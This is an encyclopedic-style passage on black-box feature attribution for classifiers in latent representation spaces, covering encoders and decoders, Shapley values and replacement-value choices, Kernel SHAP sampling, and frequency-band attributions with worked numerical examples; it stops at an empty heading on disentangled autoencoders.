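# Black-box feature attribution in latent representation spaces

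## What it means to explain a classifier from its inputs and outputs alone

Black-box feature attribution in latent representation spaces is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning classifier's decisions without access to its inner workings. An investigator sends the classifier chosen inputs, records its outputs, and summarizes them as a short list of scores. Each score belongs to a property of the input, such as a smile or the thickness of a pen stroke, whereas more familiar methods score individual pixels or words. The investigator also supplies a second model that converts images into these properties and, in many of the methods, converts the properties back into images.

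A classifier can take a photograph of a face and return the probability that the person counts as attractive. de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, trained one on CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs hand-labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. They concede that the attractiveness label is banal, but they chose it because it depends on many other attributes, including gender, age and skin tone, which ought not to influence a fair model. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, trained a deeper network for the same task. If such a classifier were behind a web interface, a user might upload a photograph, get back 0.71, and want to know whether age or the smile affected the score.

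### What a heat map leaves out

The usual answer is a heat map, or saliency map, which is a copy of the photograph in which colour marks how much each pixel contributed to the output. One way to make it using only queries is to cover a small patch of the face, query the classifier again, record how far the probability falls, and repeat with the next patch. For the 128-by-128 images that de Mijolla and colleagues used, a full map has 16,384 positions.

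An attribution map shows the user where the evidence is in an image, but the user still has to guess what it is. If the map highlights the area around the mouth, the cause could be a smile, lipstick, parted lips or the absence of a beard, because all of them occupy the same pixels. Age is hard to identify for the opposite reason. It affects the skin, hair and jawline at once, so no single region corresponds to it, and faint highlighting over the whole face fits age about as well as it fits gender.

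According to *Visual-TCAV* (2024), heat maps on CelebA look so alike that a reader can hardly tell whether the model has learned to recognise a beard, lipstick or a suit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem with birds, where the maps usually highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested heat maps on human readers. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed inside the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each one depended on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers used heat maps to rate how much each had mattered. Their ratings gave the right answer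 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the workers were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This result is worse than it first looks because the caption and the object were in different parts of the picture, and a heat map ought to show location. However, the experiment covered only two kinds of map, both computed from gradients.

### Latent features and concepts

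The user with the 0.71 would be helped more by a short list showing how much gender, age and the smile each contributed to the score. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define feature attribution as the task of giving each feature of an input a score for how strongly its particular value influenced the classifier towards its prediction. An attribution is one such score. This definition doesn't require the features to be pixels.

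To score a smile, though, 49,152 colour values (128 by 128 pixels, three colours each) have to be turned into a quantity called "smiling". An encoder does this by mapping an input to a compact set of numbers, called latent features. Bitton and colleagues used a second neural network as their encoder, trained to predict the other 39 CelebA attributes from the photograph. A decoder maps latent features back to an image that the classifier can take as input. For faces, de Mijolla and colleagues used STGAN, an image-editing network that changes chosen attributes of a photograph and is meant to leave the rest alone. It serves as a decoder without producing a full compressed description of the face.

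A latent feature may mean nothing to a person. If it does mean something and has a readable name, such as "smiling", it is a concept. Some encoders involve no learning. The Fourier transform, for example, rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad shapes at low frequencies to fine texture at high ones, and an exact formula turns the waves back into the image. An attribution method can then score each frequency band as a feature.

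Short lists of features also take less computation. Many of these methods score features with Shapley values, which come from game theory and are calculated over combinations of features. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations.

### Levels of access

The interface to a classifier limits what an explainer (the person or program that does the explaining) can compute. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, as well as the ability to fine-tune, and grey-box access covers partial views in between. Black-box access is also called query access.

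Black-box interfaces differ in what they return. Suppose that hiding the smile lowers the classifier's output from 0.71 to 0.58. An interface that returns scores shows this drop of 0.13, but one that returns only "attractive" or "not attractive", with a threshold of 0.5, gives the same label both times. Attribution from labels alone is still possible. Li and Ting's method, DFAX, measures how typical a feature's value is among inputs that received the same label and subtracts how typical it is among all the others. It doesn't need to query the classifier again once the labels are collected. Most latent methods, however, use scores. In *OCCAM*, Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) state the typical assumption that the user can submit any image and see its class scores, but can't see the classifier's weights, gradients or intermediate representations.

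Gradients give the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. An explainer could approximate them from precise enough scores, using one extra query for each of the 49,152 colour values. But no query returns activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers produce. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, represents a concept such as "striped" as a direction in one layer's activations and uses gradients to measure how the output changes along it. *α-TCAV* (2026), a recent reworking, also needs both activations and gradients. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed ConceptSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to concepts that are also directions in an intermediate layer.

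Much of the literature uses "black box" more loosely than this. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) writes its "black-box classifier" as two functions in sequence, the first of which is the activation map of a hidden layer. Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 paper on fast saliency maps has "black box classifiers" in its title, but *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes their method as applying to any *differentiable* classifier, so the user needs gradients. These papers use the term for a classifier that nobody understands, even though anyone with the model file can inspect its internals.

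*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite mistake, asserting that LIME and SHAP cannot operate in black-box settings because they need more than class probabilities. This is wrong for the usual versions of both methods, which treat the classifier purely as a function to query. Kernel SHAP, as Bitton and colleagues describe it, needs the classifier's predictions and a background set, a sample of other inputs that supplies replacement values. The background set may be the actual obstacle, because UNBOX runs without any data of its own. Query access to the classifier is separate from access to suitable photographs, which most latent methods also need.

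*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, the weakest level, partly because a black-box test still works after a change of architecture as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true of the output for each query, but an attribution is inferred from many outputs, and the guarantee covers it only to the extent that the queries resemble photographs people really upload.

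### The latent space belongs to the explainer

An explanation method that can only query a classifier has no access to the concepts in the classifier's layers, so it must use concepts from another source. Here f(x) denotes the probability that the classifier returns for image x, enc(x) the latent features of that image, and dec(z) the image that a decoder builds from latent features z. A method with a decoder explains the composite f(dec(z)) as a function of z. The classifier receives only pixels, and the method cannot observe what the classifier computes from them.

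A test by de Mijolla and colleagues illustrates this, because they wrote the classifier by hand. Its inputs were synthetic pictures of a single white shape, and it assigned one of six classes based on the number of white pixels in the top half of the picture. The explainer's latent features came from a network that had learned, without labels, to separate shape, size, orientation and position. Vertical position and size received most of the attribution. These scores correctly describe how the output responds, since moving the shape down or shrinking it lowers the count. But the rule has no variable for position or size, so a reader who concluded that the program computes the shape's vertical position and uses it would be wrong, and could not discover the error from the scores.

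Likewise, for the face, "Smiling contributed 0.08" means that the probability shifts by 0.08 in response to the change labeled "smiling" in the explainer's model. The classifier may or may not have anything inside it that corresponds to a smile.

De Mijolla and colleagues accept that explanations are only as good as the representation behind them. A property missing from the explainer's list gets no score of its own, so they add an "unlabelled" bar to their face explanations to capture the effect of such properties. If the encoder misjudges smiles, the explanation will contain the same error. And when changing one latent feature also changes another property of the image, which is called entanglement, the feature's score includes some of that property's effect.

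One of their findings shows how hard this is to rule out. For one man in CelebA, editing the attribute "young" made a barely noticeable change to the picture, yet the classifier's output changed considerably. They ran the classifier directly on a series of such edits, saw the same dependence, and concluded that it was a real pattern in the model. The check shows that the classifier responds to these edits, but they came from the same STGAN that had produced the explanation, so the check cannot distinguish a response to youth from a response to some faint by-product of the editing.

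### The common pipeline

The methods share five steps. The explainer chooses a set of features, changes some of them, produces inputs that reflect the changes, queries the classifier, and converts its outputs into scores. The methods differ most at the third step, because the explainer still has to turn a changed list of attributes into a photograph.

The direct solution is to use a decoder. For example, one can combine a man's age and hair colour with the smile and glasses of another person in the background set, decode the mixture into a face, and query the classifier with it. De Mijolla and colleagues average the results over many people from the background set and many choices of which features to keep, which yields Shapley values for the latent features.

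Bitton and colleagues object that in many real applications nobody can build the inverse map, because abstraction loses information. Many different photographs, for example, share the same 39 answers. Their method, Latent SHAP, therefore avoids decoding. It estimates a mixture's score from inputs that the classifier has already scored and whose latent features resemble the mixture.

Other methods edit the photograph itself. Russo and colleagues use a multimodal language model to name the things visible in an image, a segmentation model to outline each one, and an inpainting model to paint it out. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) finds the patches that match a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" and masks them. Both methods compute a removal score, which is the change in output when one concept alone is removed. This takes one comparison per concept and image, and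 it does not test concepts in combination.

Li and Ting would reject much of this. Under the full version of their definition, a score is acceptable only if it rests on unmodified data, and they fault LIME and the common implementations of SHAP for querying the classifier with synthetic inputs. Scores based on decoded or masked faces fail the same test. They accept that such methods serve another aim, understanding the model across the whole space of possible inputs, but they think that aim has little practical use. Their objection is stronger against a face with a blank patch over the mouth than against a convincing decoded one.

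An explainer can avoid using altered images by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier's outputs. Tokas and colleagues describe post-hoc concept bottleneck models as surrogates that predict the black box's output from concept values, with the weights of the last layer serving as the attributions. These weights describe the surrogate directly, so they describe the classifier only to the extent that the surrogate imitates it well.

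Other methods start without a list of features and search for the changes that matter. Generative causal explanations look for latent directions along which the decision shifts. Carnemolla and colleagues search over text descriptions. A language model drafts a description, an image generator draws it, the classifier scores the picture, and the score guides the next draft. The resulting phrases raise a class score and may expose a bias in the classifier, but they don't explain why the user's photograph scored 0.71.

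## How Shapley values divide a prediction among latent features

Many latent methods use Shapley values to turn the classifier's outputs into one score per feature. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to split a team's earnings when each player's worth depends on who else is on the team. In an explanation, the latent features are the players and the classifier's score is the earnings.

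The calculation starts from coalitions. A coalition S is a set of features that keep the values they have in the photograph, while all the others receive replacement values. The value function v gives a classifier score for each coalition. In the empty coalition, ∅, every feature has a replacement value, so v(∅) serves as a reference score. The full set N contains all n features, and v(N) is the score of the photograph itself. The Shapley value of feature i is

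φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in the score when i joins S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the procedure the formula describes, we start with every feature replaced and restore the photograph's values one feature at a time. φ(i) is therefore the average change in the score when feature i is restored, taken over all possible orders.

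### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 to a photograph of a young, smiling man with glasses, and the reference score is 0.30. Keeping only the smile gives 0.50. Keeping only his age gives 0.40, and keeping both gives 0.90. The glasses never change the score, whatever else the coalition contains. Three features have six orderings:

| Order of restoring the features | Smile adds | Age adds | Glasses add |
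|---|---|---|---|
| smile, age, glasses | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| smile, glasses, age | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| glasses, smile, age | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| age, smile, glasses | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| age, glasses, smile | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| glasses, age, smile | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result. For the smile, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for age alone, 1/6 for glasses alone and 1/3 for age with glasses, so the smile's Shapley value is 0.20/3 + 0.50/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.50/3 = 0.35. The three features' values add up to 0.60, the difference between the photograph's score and the reference score.

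Removal scores for the same photograph are larger. Hiding the smile lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, a drop of 0.50, and hiding his age lowers it to 0.50, a drop of 0.40. The drops add up to 0.90, which matches the photograph's score only by coincidence, although there was only 0.60 to explain. On its own the smile adds 0.20 and age adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present. Hiding either feature loses all of that 0.30, so the removal scores include it twice, while the Shapley values split it equally between the two features.

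This makes the removal score easier to interpret in one respect, since it results from a particular change to the photograph, whereas no single change in the example moves the score by 0.35. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that people can't tell from a Shapley value what to change to get a better outcome. Their example has one feature x, with an average of 0, and a score of 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 has a Shapley value of +2, yet a higher x would lower the score, because the curve peaks at 1. Likewise, a value of 0.35 for the smile doesn't mean that a broader smile would score higher.

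### The four axioms

Shapley values owe much of their standing to a theorem: they are the only way of dividing v(N) − v(∅) that satisfies four conditions.

Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to v(N) − v(∅), as 0.35, 0.25 and 0 do. In a method with a decoder, v(N) may be the classifier's score for a reconstructed photograph. If the reconstruction loses a detail that the classifier responds to, the attributions still add up exactly to v(N) − v(∅), but that total is wrong for the original photograph.

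The symmetry axiom gives equal scores to two features that contribute equally to every coalition. The dummy axiom gives a score of 0 to a feature that never changes the prediction, like the glasses above. For latent features, the dummy axiom applies to the decoder and classifier together. A decoder that also smooths the skin whenever it removes glasses can give glasses a non-zero score, even if the classifier does not use them.

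The last condition is linearity. If a service averages the probabilities from two classifiers, each feature's attribution for the service must be the average of its attributions for the two classifiers. Kumar and colleagues state the condition for sums and call it additivity.

Removal scores satisfy every condition except efficiency. A rule that always restores the smile before age satisfies every condition except symmetry, and would give 0.20 and 0.40 in the example. Lundberg and Lee (2017) thought symmetry was unnecessary. Their paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and replaced the list of conditions with local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (an absent feature scores 0) and consistency (a feature's score can't fall if all its marginal contributions rise or stay the same).

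Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample to the claim that only Shapley values satisfy Lundberg and Lee's three conditions. Their model multiplies three features, each equal to 1 in the input and almost always 0 elsewhere. Adding the features in one fixed order satisfies all three conditions but gives all the credit to the last feature, while Shapley values give each feature a third. A later uniqueness proof, in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), includes a symmetry condition, which leaves the Shapley formula unchanged.

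Kumar and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that additivity is natural for models that add up their features but much less so for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, every feature receives the same share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest. The equal split of the 0.30 in the face example also follows from the axioms, and no query to the classifier could confirm or refute it.

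### Choosing replacement values

The axioms determine how to turn coalition scores into attributions, but not how to compute the scores. A classifier that needs a whole face as input can't directly score a coalition that leaves out age. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem alone can't justify any one method, because many methods apply the same formula to different value functions and get very different attributions.

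The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, a single reference face that supplies all the replacement values. Users can choose one that suits their question. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares whatever the applicant can't change, such as age, so that those features score 0 and the explanation covers only the rest. But often there is no obvious baseline, and a different face would give different scores.

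Independent replacement averages over a background set instead. De Mijolla and colleagues use the value function

v(S) = average over background images x′ of f(dec(z_S(x), z_rest(x′)))

where z_S(x) contains the kept latent features of the photograph and z_rest(x′) contains the remaining features of someone else. All the replacements in one mixture come from the same person, so they fit one another, but they need not fit the features kept from the photograph.

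Some methods go further and draw every missing feature separately, which also changes the reference score. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Drawing whole rows of data gives a reference score of 0.5, while drawing each feature separately gives 0.25. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated the variant with separate draws as the clearest of those it tested, although this variant produces impossible combinations of feature values most often.

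Conditional replacement averages only over inputs that agree with the features in the coalition. If the coalition keeps "young", the replacement hair colours come from young people. Independent replacement is also called "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie.

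A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a classifier returns 0.80 for any face without grey hair and 0.40 for any face with it. Half of the people in the background set are young, and 10% of the young people and 90% of the old people have grey hair. The photograph shows a young woman without grey hair, so the classifier returns 0.80.

| Replacement values | Reference score | Hair colour | Young |
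|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: an old, grey-haired face | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Independent replacement | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Under conditional replacement, restoring "young" first adds 0.16, raising the score from 0.60 to 0.76, because 90% of young people score 0.80 and 10% score 0.40. Restoring hair colour then adds only 0.04. If hair colour is restored first, it adds 0.20 and "young" adds nothing. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.12 for hair colour and 0.08 for "young".

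The last two rows both describe something true. Making this woman look older without changing her hair would leave her score at 0.80, which fits the value of 0 for "young". But the classifier gives young people 0.76 on average and old people 0.44, and only the conditional scores reflect this difference.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third answer, which depends on why the features correlate. If ageing turns hair grey, restoring "young" should change the hair too, and the causal scores are the same 0.12 and 0.08. If some third factor causes both, the scores return to 0.20 and 0. Users therefore need a causal diagram of the latent features, which they can't get by querying the classifier.

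For a linear model, the difference can be calculated exactly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a feature's Shapley value under independent replacement as β(x − μ), the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Suppose a model has two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the model ignores the first and gives the second a weight of β, conditional replacement gives the first a score of ρβx₁/2, where x₁ is its value. This score is 0 only if the features are uncorrelated or x₁ equals its mean.

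Conditional replacement can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use when the data are real. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received no credit under independent replacement because the model didn't use it. When they included it under conditional replacement, it received credit and the other features' scores shrank.

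### The dispute over realistic inputs

The objection to independent replacement is that it queries the classifier with inputs unlike its training data. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) shows an example in which the pixels in a coalition come from one handwritten digit and the rest come from another, producing images that look like noise. The Shapley value depends on the neural network's output for these images, which may have little to do with its behaviour on real digits.

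One experiment compared independent and conditional replacement on synthetic data with 20 features. In 99% of the data points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value. The rest were outliers, in which the first five features had the opposite sign. The detector separated the two groups perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest scores. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement produced far fewer errors. The test assumes that the detector flags outliers because of those five features, which its perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee.

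In their second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Under independent replacement the score for sex fell to zero, while under conditional replacement it hardly changed. Frye and colleagues take this as evidence that independent replacement hides bias. It does hide that the predictions still track sex, but the zero correctly indicates that changing the entry for sex alone would not alter the output.

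Kumar and colleagues had already argued that independent and conditional replacement both have problems. They agree that independent replacement produces unrealistic inputs. In their example, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, and independent replacement breaks that relation almost every time. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs, but it requires a model of how the features depend on one another for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. It also makes the scores depend on which features the user lists, since adding an exact duplicate of one feature changes the scores of the others as well. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance.

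Sundararajan and Najmi found a practical problem with conditional replacement that especially affects latent features. Suppose the explainer averages over the inputs in the data that match the kept features exactly. If the features are continuous, as many latent features are, no other input matches. The first feature in any ordering then moves the score to its final value and the others add nothing, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same attribution. When they added a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes data set, all ten features received identical attributions. Counting near matches helps, but the result then depends on how close a match must be.

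Chen and colleagues replied to Kumar that each choice suits a different purpose. They explained a model of loan defaults using data from a lending site, then let applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement, which credits only features that the model uses.

One experiment tested attribution as a way to learn about the world rather than the model. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement because it shared credit within each group. But independent replacement improved with a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated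 genes, so part of conditional replacement's advantage came from compensating for the lasso.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that one can manipulate scores from independent replacement by changing a model's predictions only where no data lie. This is a serious weakness for an outside auditor, because the classifier's owner controls how it behaves on unnatural mixtures of features.

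Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, criticises both kinds of replacement. A realistic substitute for a word can carry sentiment of its own. In one of his examples, a language model classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" in the variant "plot is fun but brief" raised the negative score from 0.03 to 0.51, so "plot" could appear to count against the negative classification even though it supports it. Lu prefers replacements that give the classifier as little information as possible about the label.

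Li and Ting reject explanations built on synthetic inputs but accept one form of Shapley value, in which the classifier is retrained on every subset of features. They consider this computationally infeasible, and someone with only query access couldn't retrain the classifier. Others try to make conditional replacement practical. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) takes replacements from the training inputs that are closest to the input being explained on the kept features alone, and *shapr* (2025) is a software package with a range of conditional estimators.

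In practice, Shapley values are commonly computed by treating features as independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP, their method for arbitrary models, assumes independent features when estimating those expectations. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software also default to independent replacement. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend that every study report its value function, because conditional expectations and independent replacement agree in general only when the features are independent.

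Someone choosing a latent space for an explanation can try to make its features independent by using an encoder that learns coordinates as close to independent as possible. If the encoder succeeds, the dispute disappears. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024), which explains a classifier of radar images, presents the latent space of an image generator as the remedy for dependent features. But compressing an image doesn't by itself make the coordinates independent, and named concepts such as age, grey hair and beards are clearly dependent.

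The latent method uses independent replacement, even though De Mijolla and Frye worked on both it and the paper against unrealistic inputs. A decoded mixture looks like a face, but such a face may rarely occur in the data, such as a young woman's with a grey beard, in which case the decoder and classifier have had little training on such faces. For a user who wants to know what the classifier responds to, independent replacement is the better choice as long as the decoded faces look natural. For an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, a score of 0 for age or gender under independent replacement does not rule it out, so the conditional scores are worth the extra modelling.

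### Computing the values

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten latent features give 1,024, so an explainer can evaluate them all and apply the formula. With 100 background faces per coalition, this takes about 102,000 queries, which is a lot for a paid interface but trivial for a classifier on the explainer's own machine. A 128-by-128 photograph has 16,384 pixel positions and therefore 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ coalitions, a number with 4,933 digits. The advantage of a latent space shrinks as the list of concepts grows. The 39 CelebA attributes that Bitton and colleagues used give about 550 billion coalitions, so a method that scores all 39 has to approximate their Shapley values.

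Permutation sampling is the most direct approximation. The explainer draws a random ordering, restores the features in that order, records each change in the score, and averages each feature's changes over many orderings. The changes within any one ordering add up to v(N) − v(∅), so efficiency holds even with a single ordering, although the individual scores carry sampling error. With ten features, every ordering passes through nine coalitions between the empty and the full one. After 114 orderings, the explainer has made at least as many evaluations, counting repeats, as it would need to enumerate all 1,024 coalitions and compute the Shapley values exactly.

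Kernel SHAP gets the same values from a regression. It fits a model that predicts v(S) by adding up one number for each feature in S:

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φ(i), summing over the features i in S

Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition and weights its squared error by

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, because the denominator is 0. In effect, the regression must match those two scores exactly, which fixes φ₀ at v(∅) and makes the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). Software can build this in as a constraint or, as *shapr* does, replace infinity with a large constant such as a million.

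The face example is small enough to check by hand. With three features, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3. Restoring the smile alone raises the score 0.20 above the reference, and restoring it last adds 0.50. With the total fixed at 0.60, the regression gives the smile the average of these two increases, 0.35. For age, the increases are 0.10 and 0.40, which average 0.25, and for glasses both are 0. These averages already add up to 0.60, so the constraint doesn't change them.

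The weights vary more when there are more features. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, or 70 times less. The smallest and largest coalitions get more weight because they isolate the effect of a single feature, either on its own or as the only one missing. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input, also uses a weighted regression, but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that its usual weights divide non-linear effects differently from Shapley values.

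When there are too many coalitions to list, Kernel SHAP samples them. As *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes, the explainer draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(n − s)] and then picks a coalition of that size at random. This makes each coalition's chance of selection proportional to w(S), so the regression must weight all draws equally. Applying w(S) again would count the weights twice and give the wrong values.

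Regression can use queries more efficiently than permutation sampling because each coalition helps estimate the values of all the features at once. The 2016 paper compared the two on a decision tree with ten features, and a penalised form of regression gave much more accurate values. The estimates from sampled coalitions also converge to the exact values, as *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms on an example small enough to enumerate every coalition.

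A newer scheme, recommended by *PolySHAP* (2026), keeps the regression but samples coalitions by their leverage scores, which measure how much each coalition can influence the fit. For Kernel SHAP, this means drawing every coalition size from 1 to n − 1 equally often. With ten features, coalitions of one or nine make up 39% of the draws under the original scheme and 22% under leverage sampling. The draws are no longer proportional to w(S), so the regression has to correct for the difference. The scheme has an accuracy guarantee, and the number of coalitions it requires grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

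All of these figures assume that v(S) can be computed for any coalition. Independent replacement with a decoder needs only ordinary queries to do this. Conditional replacement first needs a model that can fill in the missing features for every coalition. Frye and colleagues train one network that accepts any subset of features, which avoids fitting 1,024 separate models for ten features, but the network's errors carry over into the scores.

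### Global Shapley values

The values so far are local, meaning that they explain one prediction. To describe a classifier's behaviour over a whole data set, de Mijolla and colleagues average them:

Φ(i) = average over labelled examples (x, y) of φ(i), computed for the probability of the correct class y

These global Shapley values add up to the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, minus the average it would give if photographs and labels were paired at random. Each value is one latent feature's contribution to that difference. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.85 on average, and the data contain two classes of equal size, the values add up to 0.35.

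A global value therefore measures how much a feature contributes to correct predictions, rather than how much it influences the output. In the worked example, the smile contributed 0.35 to "attractive". If the photograph's label were "not attractive", the same smile would enter the average as −0.35. Smiling can strongly affect a classifier's output and still have a global value near 0 if it is unrelated to the labels. Averaging the absolute local values instead measures the size of the effect, which is how Chen and colleagues ranked their genes.

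Local and global values can also have opposite signs. In de Mijolla and colleagues' test with white shapes, size was one of the two most important features overall. But size had a negative value for one very large shape entirely in the bottom half of the picture, because large shapes usually have many white pixels in the top half and this one had none.

The choice of replacement values also affects global scores. Frye and colleagues trained a network to tell younger from older abalone, a kind of sea snail, using closely correlated measurements of length and weight. Independent replacement produced a large negative global value for one measurement, as if the network would be more accurate without it. The conditional values were positive. Independent replacement had relied too heavily on combinations of length and weight that rarely occur in real animals.

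Even a correct global value doesn't show whether a feature is dispensable. *Null importance* (2026) explains that whether it is dispensable depends on what it adds when all the other features are available, while a Shapley value averages its contribution over every coalition, including those in which a close substitute is missing. A global value can also change with the sample of data used to estimate it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) notes that existing software for conditional replacement gives no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and develops a method to provide them.

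## Attribution with a decoder: mixing latent features and querying the result

With a decoder, an explainer can score any coalition of latent features directly by building an image that has those features and sending it to the classifier. De Mijolla and colleagues turned this idea into a general framework that accepts any encoder and decoder. When these were learned, they used networks that were already publicly available.

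### From a coalition to a query

For each coalition S of latent features, the explainer encodes the photograph and a background picture, takes the features in S from the photograph and the rest from the background, decodes the mixture and queries the classifier with the result. The average score over many background pictures is v(S), the coalition's value under independent replacement. The Shapley formula converts these values into attributions.

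De Mijolla and colleagues estimated each attribution by random sampling, using 10,000 samples in most experiments and 5,000 for faces. If each sample is one comparison with and without the feature, it takes two queries, so ten features at 10,000 samples each take 200,000 queries. That is about twice as many as enumerating all 1,024 coalitions with 100 background pictures each, but every sample can use a different background picture.

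### Frequency bands

Of the representations tested, only the Fourier transform has an exact inverse. An image with n pixels has n Fourier modes. Each mode is a wave with a horizontal and a vertical frequency between 0 (a uniform colour) and 1/2 (one oscillation every two pixels).

De Mijolla and colleagues used frequencies to study adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other was trained to resist such changes. For one picture, an adversarial change switched the ordinary network's answer from "horse" to "ship", while the robust network kept its answer. They attributed the ordinary network's mistake to high frequencies, the fine detail that people barely see, and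 the robust network's prediction entirely to low frequencies. They found the same contrast when they averaged over the whole data set and when they tested larger photographs from ImageNet.

This links robustness to low frequencies in these networks. It doesn't show that ignoring high frequencies would make a network robust, because adversarial training may also change other things.

A band's score can also depend on whether the explainer scores its modes individually or treats the band as a single feature. On CIFAR-10 the researchers scored individual modes and added up the scores within each band. The ImageNet images had 224 by 224 modes, so there they scored each of 25 bands as a single feature. Suppose the model's output rises by 0.30 only when three modes are all present, two from band A and one from band B. If the explainer scores modes individually, each gets 0.10, so band A gets 0.20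 and band B gets 0.10. If it scores whole bands, each band gets 0.15.

Attribution to frequencies is most useful when the question is about a property that frequencies describe, such as texture. For a network that sorts photographs into 47 textures, the attributions for "banded" and "woven" pictures had clear peaks at high frequencies, where regular patterns should appear. Heat maps of the same pictures did not make clear whether colour, shape or texture had driven the prediction.

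In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020), Singh, Ha and colleagues had already proposed this change of variables for attribution methods in general. If T is an invertible transform and s = T(x), they explain f(T⁻¹(s)) as a function of s. They applied this to a network that estimated the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass, to check whether it had learned physics or an artefact of the simulation. The network relied most on a band of scales that seems to correspond to galaxy clusters, which cosmologists already knew to be sensitive to the density. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) applies the same construction to principal components, which can merge several strongly correlated measurements into one feature.

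Singh and colleagues also tested four methods on 500 simulated data sets, in each of which a single frequency determined the label. A method made an error if it failed to rank that frequency first. SHAP, the only one of the four with a version that needs only queries, made an error 4.0% of the time. Their preferred method did so 0.4% of the time, but it splits up the calculations inside the network's layers, so someone with only query access can't use it.

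### Disentangled autoencoders

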